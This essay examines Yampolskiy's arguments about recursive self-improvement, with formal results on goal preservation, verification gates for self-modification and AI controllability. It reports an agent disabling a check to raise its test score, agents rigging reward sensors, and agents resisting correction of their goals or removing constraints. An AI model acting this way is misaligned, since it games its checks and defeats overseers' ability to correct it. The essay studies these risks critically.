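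He also reported an older and stricter claim from Mahoney's first post, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, but this claim is false. Thomas McCabe (2008), replying on the same list, quoted a counterexample from Peter de Blanc in which a machine outputs a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines can be no more complex than the first, so eventually a machine must output one more complex than itself. The complexity grows only because the model number gets longer, which also explains the log n in Mahoney's theorem.

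The theorem is sound, but it doesn't limit what the nth program can do, because complexity is a poor measure of skill. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that a string of random bits has the highest complexity of all, so a machine could raise its own complexity just by storing random bits. Complexity also doesn't account for running time. A commenter on LessWrong's *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gave the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games to play. But the one-game version is a beginner, and it would take too long to improve to be useful to someone who wants a strong opponent now.

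Yampolskiy compared RSI to a perpetual motion machine, arguing that intelligence is a resource like energy and a system cannot make more of it from nothing. AlphaZero is a counterexample to this argument too, because no law conserves skill at Go. He also quoted John von Neumann's remark that above a critical size, automata can build others more complex than themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that von Neumann was describing "the potentiality to do things", so his remark is compatible with Mahoney's bound.

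The bound also applies only to a closed system. Mahoney, in a message quoted by another list member, Denis (2008), defined RSI as using no outside information beyond what was available at the start, so he excluded machine learning and human education. A real machine can take in data from the world. A camera that delivers a million bits of unpredictable data per second supplies 20 bits in 20 millionths of a second. Zenil and colleagues note that a machine can work without people and still read instruments and run experiments.

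Mahoney's theorem does rule out learning facts about the world without observing it. A sealed machine could become much better at mathematics, but neither it nor any successor it designed could determine how a coin landed outside. This partly answers Yampolskiy's open question of whether RSI could take place in an isolated system. The machine would remain ignorant of many facts but would not necessarily be weak.

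### Two arguments for impossibility

Yampolskiy also sketched a formal proof that deliberate RSI is impossible. Suppose a program R₁ cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution process, so R₁ could solve the problem after all. This contradicts the assumption, so R₁ cannot rewrite itself into a program that solves the problem. Informally, an agent that can build a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it builds. Mahoney had made much the same point in 2008.

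The proof uses "cannot" in two senses. Suppose R₁ would need a thousand years to solve the problem with its present code, but could spend a day writing a better program that solves it in an hour. R₁ cannot solve the problem in any useful time with its present code, but it can do so in 25 hours if rewriting counts as part of the solution.

If "cannot" means "cannot in its current form", rewriting causes no contradiction. If it means "cannot ever, even by rewriting itself", the conclusion follows only because the assumption already contains it. Rewriting still helps, because the next problem of the same kind takes an hour. Yudkowsky compared this sort of reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

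The other argument is about self-knowledge. Yampolskiy wrote that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no memory to record the result. Any memory it adds becomes part of the system and must be modeled too, which requires still more memory, without end.

Kleene's recursion theorem answers part of this. For any computable transformation f of programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). A program can therefore obtain its own complete source code and use it. A *quine*, a program that prints its own text, shows how. It consists of a template and instructions that print the template with a copy of the template inserted into it, which produces the whole program. The program doesn't need a smaller copy of itself inside each copy, because it uses the same template twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to print.

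Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. The regress therefore does not prevent a machine from studying and rewriting its own code. They also proved that no general method can decide whether such a rewrite is an improvement, so the problem of checking remains.

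Part of Yampolskiy's argument holds. A machine with finite memory can't hold a full running copy of itself, including everything in that memory, and still have room to spare. It also can't generally predict its conclusions faster than it can reach them. A machine can also have its own source code without understanding it. Yampolskiy observed that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggested that a machine's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself. He called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The obstacle may be real, but nobody has shown that understanding must fall behind complexity, and a machine made of separate parts could improve one part without understanding the rest.

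### Keeping the same goals

Because recursive self-improvement may replace nearly all of a system's code, Yampolskiy asked what "self" refers to in "self-improvement". He suggested describing the system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This makes goal preservation part of the definition, but the paper includes little on how to ensure it.

He raised the possibility that some code, such as the encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, must stay the same from one generation to the next. He compared such code to DNA that many related species share. Lenat did something similar when he prevented Eurisko from changing its own scoring code. But freezing code may not be enough, because the rest of the program has to interpret it. A goal stated as "win games" will lead to different behaviour if a later version defines "game" differently.

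The alternative is to prove that each new version has the same goals. A safety proof covers only the source code it was written for, so someone has to redo it after every rewrite. Yampolskiy suspected that this would be easier for slightly modified code than for an entirely new program. That is plausible for small changes, but by his definition RSI can replace the whole algorithm with a different approach, and an old proof would help least after such a rewrite.

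Drawing on J. Storrs Hall, Yampolskiy also warned that a machine that becomes smarter and more rational is likely to remove its programmers' constraints, treating them as biases. But if a constraint is part of the utility function, the case for goal preservation applies and the agent has no reason to remove it. Removing a constraint looks like an improvement when it is a separate rule that stops the agent from reaching outcomes it values. Yampolskiy hoped that a seed AI could be programmed to stop at a certain level of intelligence and await instructions, but the machine might remove that constraint too.

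Errors could also build up unnoticed. Yampolskiy compared them to mutations in living things. A bug that does no visible harm is hard to detect, so it passes to the next generation, where other bugs may add to it. Enough bugs may eventually make the system misjudge its successors or break down. Unlike his 99 percent argument of 2014, this argument doesn't require any single change to be disastrous.

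The comparison with mutations is limited because a program that completely replaces its code also removes the old bugs, though it may introduce new ones. Bugs in the part that evaluates successors are the most worrying. A faulty evaluator may approve a successor whose own evaluator is worse, so the effects of a bug can outlast the code that contained it.

### Convergence on one design

In the most speculative part of the paper, RSI Convergence Theory, Yampolskiy proposed that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software architecture, whatever seed AI they started from. The final design would be a practical relative of Hutter's AIXI. He titled the section "RSI Convergence Theorem", but he called the idea an intuition and offered no proof.

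His reasoning was that if intelligence has an upper limit, several systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then shrink their source code to gain speed, until each arrives at the smallest program with that level of ability. He named several conditions under which convergence fails:

- Intelligence may have no upper limit.
- Many different programs may have the maximum ability and the same algorithmic complexity.
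- The systems may not be general intelligences, and may have adapted to different environments.

It is also doubtful that a faster program would be smaller. Short programs are often slow, as with AlphaZero before its games of self-play, and a longer program that stores what it has learned may answer much faster. Algorithmic complexity is also uncomputable, so a system has no general way to confirm that it has found the smallest program.

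Even if the architectures converged, the systems could still have different goals. Omohundro's two chess machines, for example, could be identical except for their utility functions. Yampolskiy nevertheless inferred that convergence would produce a singleton. He also suggested that distant superintelligences would cooperate without communicating, because each would recognise the other as the same agent and could predict its actions. Both inferences require the systems to share goals as well as a design.

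He addressed this gap in one sentence of the AGI-15 version, where he postulated that goals would converge too, because of "basic economic drives" such as gathering resources and self-preservation. But an agent pursues these as means to its other goals, and two machines that need the same resources for different purposes have a reason to compete for them.

Yampolskiy expected the debate about recursive self-improvement to continue until someone found an insurmountable obstacle or built a working example. He concluded that we are "probably very far from reaching" the limits. A machine could therefore improve itself for a limited time, stop for good, and still look like a superintelligence to us.

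## Proofs, AI systems and Yampolskiy's own views from 2016 to 2026

When Yampolskiy wrote in 2014, the main formal result supporting goal preservation was Hibbard's short proposition. Two later papers went further, one covering agents that choose perfectly and the other covering agents that make small mistakes.

### Agents that choose perfectly

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it values the future.

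| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Whose choices it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Gives itself a goal that is always met |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self's | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its changed self's | Keeps acting on its original goal |

The chess program that set its own utility to 1 was a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent may have a sensible goal, but it predicts the future as though nothing could change how it chooses. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and wreck its computer because it predicts that it will choose just as well afterwards.

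For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. An optimal agent wouldn't install a worse successor, because doing so would be a worse action than carrying on unchanged. The theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, while Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never changes itself.

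The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself will do, an assumption Yampolskiy had attacked. Everitt and colleagues described removing this assumption as an important next step. Their proof therefore confirms Omohundro's reasoning but does not answer Yampolskiy's objection to it.

Realistic agents also have drawbacks. They resist designers who want to correct a badly written goal. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason to stop learning. A realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the program that reports who won.

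Everitt and Hutter dealt with that last problem by giving the agent two predictions of its reward, one of what its sensor will show and one of what the true utility function would award, given its current beliefs about that function. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, which prevents it from rigging the sensor. For example, if there are ten possible rewards and the agent has no idea which one a certain state deserves, the second prediction gives the top reward a chance of one in ten. Rigging the sensor would make the agent nearly sure of seeing that reward, so the predictions would disagree. Everitt and Hutter worked this out for a single action followed by a single reward.

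### Agents that make small mistakes

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak dropped the assumption of perfect choice. They studied the *ε-optimizer*, an agent whose choices fall short of the best available expected value by at most ε. It earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If the agent can modify itself, the value it may be losing by step t, compared with its original policy, is at most the smaller of

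ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

The bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step. The agent's first choice can fall short by at most ε, so γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the most the agent can lose is 100, which is everything.

| Steps taken | Worst-case loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
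| 700 | 11 |
| 900 | 85 |
| 917 | 100 |

An agent that discounts this way gives almost no weight to step 917, so a change that ruins everything from then on barely lowers its discounted utility now. The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the sooner the damage can come. The loss can be total after about 66 steps with γ = 0.9, but only after about 11,500 with γ = 0.999. These are worst cases, and many ε-optimizers would do far better. However, Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of the bound.

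They found no such decline in agents that choose perfectly based on slightly wrong information, such as an inaccurate utility function or inaccurate beliefs about the environment. These agents pick successors that do well according to the same information, so the loss doesn't grow, though it can still be large. With γ = 0.99, a utility function that is off by up to 0.01 reduces performance by at most 2 out of 100. But if the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by up to 0.01, the bound on the loss is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that. Such an agent may do very badly from its first step, whether or not it can modify itself.

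This gives the 99 percent argument some support if the agent's errors are in its choices, because even a tiny, fixed shortfall can lead to a complete loss of the original goal without any single disastrous decision. The support is weaker if the errors are in the agent's beliefs, since modification then adds nothing to the harm.

Yampolskiy's case falls outside both categories. His agent is unsure what a modification will do, like someone who finds an unlabelled pill. In the model both papers use, the agent chooses its next policy and gets exactly that policy. It has beliefs only about the environment and does not reason separately about its own error rate. Tětek and colleagues asked whether an agent that could do so would be more reluctant to modify itself, but did not answer the question.

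### Yampolskiy on runaway improvement

By 2017, Yampolskiy had begun to argue against the limits he had described in 2015. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, had given six reasons why AI might surpass people without improving at a runaway pace. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, matched each reason to a passage in his 2015 paper, found the two sets almost identical, and argued that these reasons were weaker than they looked.

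Both men had predicted diminishing returns, since a system finds the easy improvements first. Yampolskiy now replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … This series does grow without limit, but extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. At one improvement a day, passing 20 would take more than 700,000 years, far too slow for an intelligence explosion. If gains halve each time (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), their total never reaches 1, which is the possibility Walsh had in mind. Yampolskiy added that later discoveries might be bigger than earlier ones and called this "just as possible", but he gave no evidence that it was.

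Walsh had also objected that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Yampolskiy thought this was probably the strongest of the six objections. He answered that a superintelligence beats people at everything, including AI research, so it could improve its successors as far as physics allows. His answer assumes that a superintelligence already exists, so it doesn't help with the harder question of whether a system at about human level could turn itself into one.

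He was more convincing on physical and logical limits. But the physical limits may be too far away to matter, and a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be far more capable than people.

### Yampolskiy on goals and control

Yampolskiy also changed his account of wireheading. In 2014 he had suggested that an agent might see through its assigned goal and switch to an easier one. In the 2020 paper on bargaining, Miller and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, wrote that this contradicts the logic that an agent judges a new goal by its old one. They argued that if a machine tampers with the counter that tracks its progress, its goal was always to raise the counter, and its designers were mistaken about it. They thus took Omohundro's position and abandoned the meta-goal argument.

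The same paper contains a better argument that goals may drift, one that doesn't depend on the agent making mistakes. An AI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance trustworthy, each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both, expecting to get more of what it originally wanted. A powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their new goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI now works against making paperclips, even though each change to its goal was rational at the time.

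Miller and colleagues suggested that, as a safeguard, the AI could accept the first change only with a clause barring later changes that it would reject under its original goal. But that clause would make it a less reliable ally. Their whole argument applies only if the AI cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its goal. An AI with no rivals would have little reason to change its goal as part of a bargain.

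In 2014 Yampolskiy had called wireheading unsolved. By 2022 his main claim was that people cannot fully control advanced AI, which he argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). He repeated this in September 2026 on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He said controlling such a system would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it. In 2015 he had applied a similar comparison to self-improvement, likening it to perpetual motion.

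*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks an earlier podcast version of this argument into premises. Three of them are that an existential disaster allows no second chance, that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where a proof about its program won't cover them.

The point about outside code is good, because a verified program that fetches instructions from elsewhere can behave in ways its proof didn't cover. The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker, because a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, while no known law requires the risks from successive changes to add up to certainty. If those risks shrink fast enough, the chance that no change ever goes wrong can stay above 98 percent. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that 98 percent is not a guarantee and is too low when human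 survival is at stake. But that reply supports only the claim that nobody can guarantee safety, which is much weaker than the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

Yampolskiy tends to merge his prediction of human extinction with his claim that superintelligence can't be controlled. Hagens asked him about the 99 percent chance of extinction for which he is known. Yampolskiy answered that the figure stands for the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, so it isn't an estimate that new evidence could raise or lower. It is unrelated to the 99 percent accuracy in the 2014 paper.

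He also said that he had heard no real counterargument, only the hope that AI will help make AI safe. Conitzer (2026) also doubts that hope in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. If people hand all alignment research to an AI, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right without its help.

Other prominent people were also worried. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quoted Alexandr Wang of Meta, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". They were warning of a danger, not arguing that control is impossible.

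### New proofs about checking changes

Yampolskiy told Hagens that he was trying to publish additional proofs of impossibility. Some of the most relevant recent ones come from other researchers. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, considered an automatic gate that must approve or reject every update a machine proposes for itself. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a test input, and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. Someone then proposes an update that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

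- If the gate approves the update, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects the update, it outputs 1, so the gate has turned down a real improvement.

No gate that always reaches a verdict can avoid both errors. Moser and colleagues proved that using randomness doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Asking the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging each one, doesn't help either.

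However, as with Rice's theorem, a gate can avoid the dangerous error by approving only changes it can prove safe. The result therefore does not rule out a safe machine, but it limits how fast one can improve.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the impossibility to later versions of a system. No algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it modifies itself, and adding a more capable supervisor only raises the same problem for the supervisor. The same reply applies, but it requires giving up more. The paper treats open-ended self-modification as part of what makes a system a genuine AGI, and a machine that accepts only provable changes loses some of that ability. Nobody knows how capable such a machine could become.

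Moser and colleagues proposed a more practical approach. A gate that runs each of a limited number of proposals for a limited time can reliably find one that scores better within that time, if one exists. But they also constructed a series of updates in which every step raises this time-limited score and lowers the true one, so a machine could pass every test while getting steadily worse.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that approves or rejects a system's changes to itself. The risks of approving unsafe changes must add up to a finite total, and the chances of approving good changes must add up to infinity, or the system will stop improving. A gate that rejects every change meets only the first condition.

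An invented example shows how they conflict. Suppose safe changes score on average two points higher on a test than unsafe ones, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The gate allows a risk of 0.01/n² at the nth change and sets its pass mark to match.

| Change | Risk of approving it if unsafe | Chance of approving it if safe | Testing needed to keep that chance at 37% |
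|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 37% | 1 test |
| 10th | 0.01% | 4.3% | About 3 tests |
| 100th | 0.0001% | 0.3% | About 5 tests |
| 1,000th | 0.000001% | 0.015% | About 7 tests |

With one test per change, almost no changes soon pass the gate. Averaging a few more tests solves this, and the number needed grows slowly. This is the best reply to Yampolskiy's claim that errors must pile up, since a machine can keep improving without losing its goal by testing a little more each time. It works only if the tests' errors are independent and the tests measure the right thing. Moser and colleagues' declining machine doesn't meet the second condition.

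### How far self-improvement has come

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working software for recursive self-improvement existed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, and it keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In one experiment, a version raised its score by disabling a check instead of fixing the fault that the check was there to detect, which is wireheading in the strict sense, like Eurisko's parasite.

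The agent improved the tools and procedures around a language model but did not change the model itself or the method for choosing which versions to build on. It therefore falls somewhere between Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler and the full recursion he had in mind.

Companies usually mean something else by the term. Conitzer distinguishes AI that speeds up research while people still do some of the steps, which already seems to be happening, from AI that designs a better successor alone. In a small trial, he asked a publicly available model to train a new language model from scratch. It did so from a single prompt and then found ways to improve the result, but the new model was far weaker than the one that built it. He also describes a middle case in which people only approve each step and may end up approving steps they no longer understand.

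Faster research alone would not show that improvement is recursive, since Yampolskiy's compiler also speeds up at first. Recursion in his sense would require each generation of models to speed up the work on the next, with people doing less of that work each time. Yampolskiy told Hagens that he expects this process to start around 2027 but doesn't know how long it will take after that.
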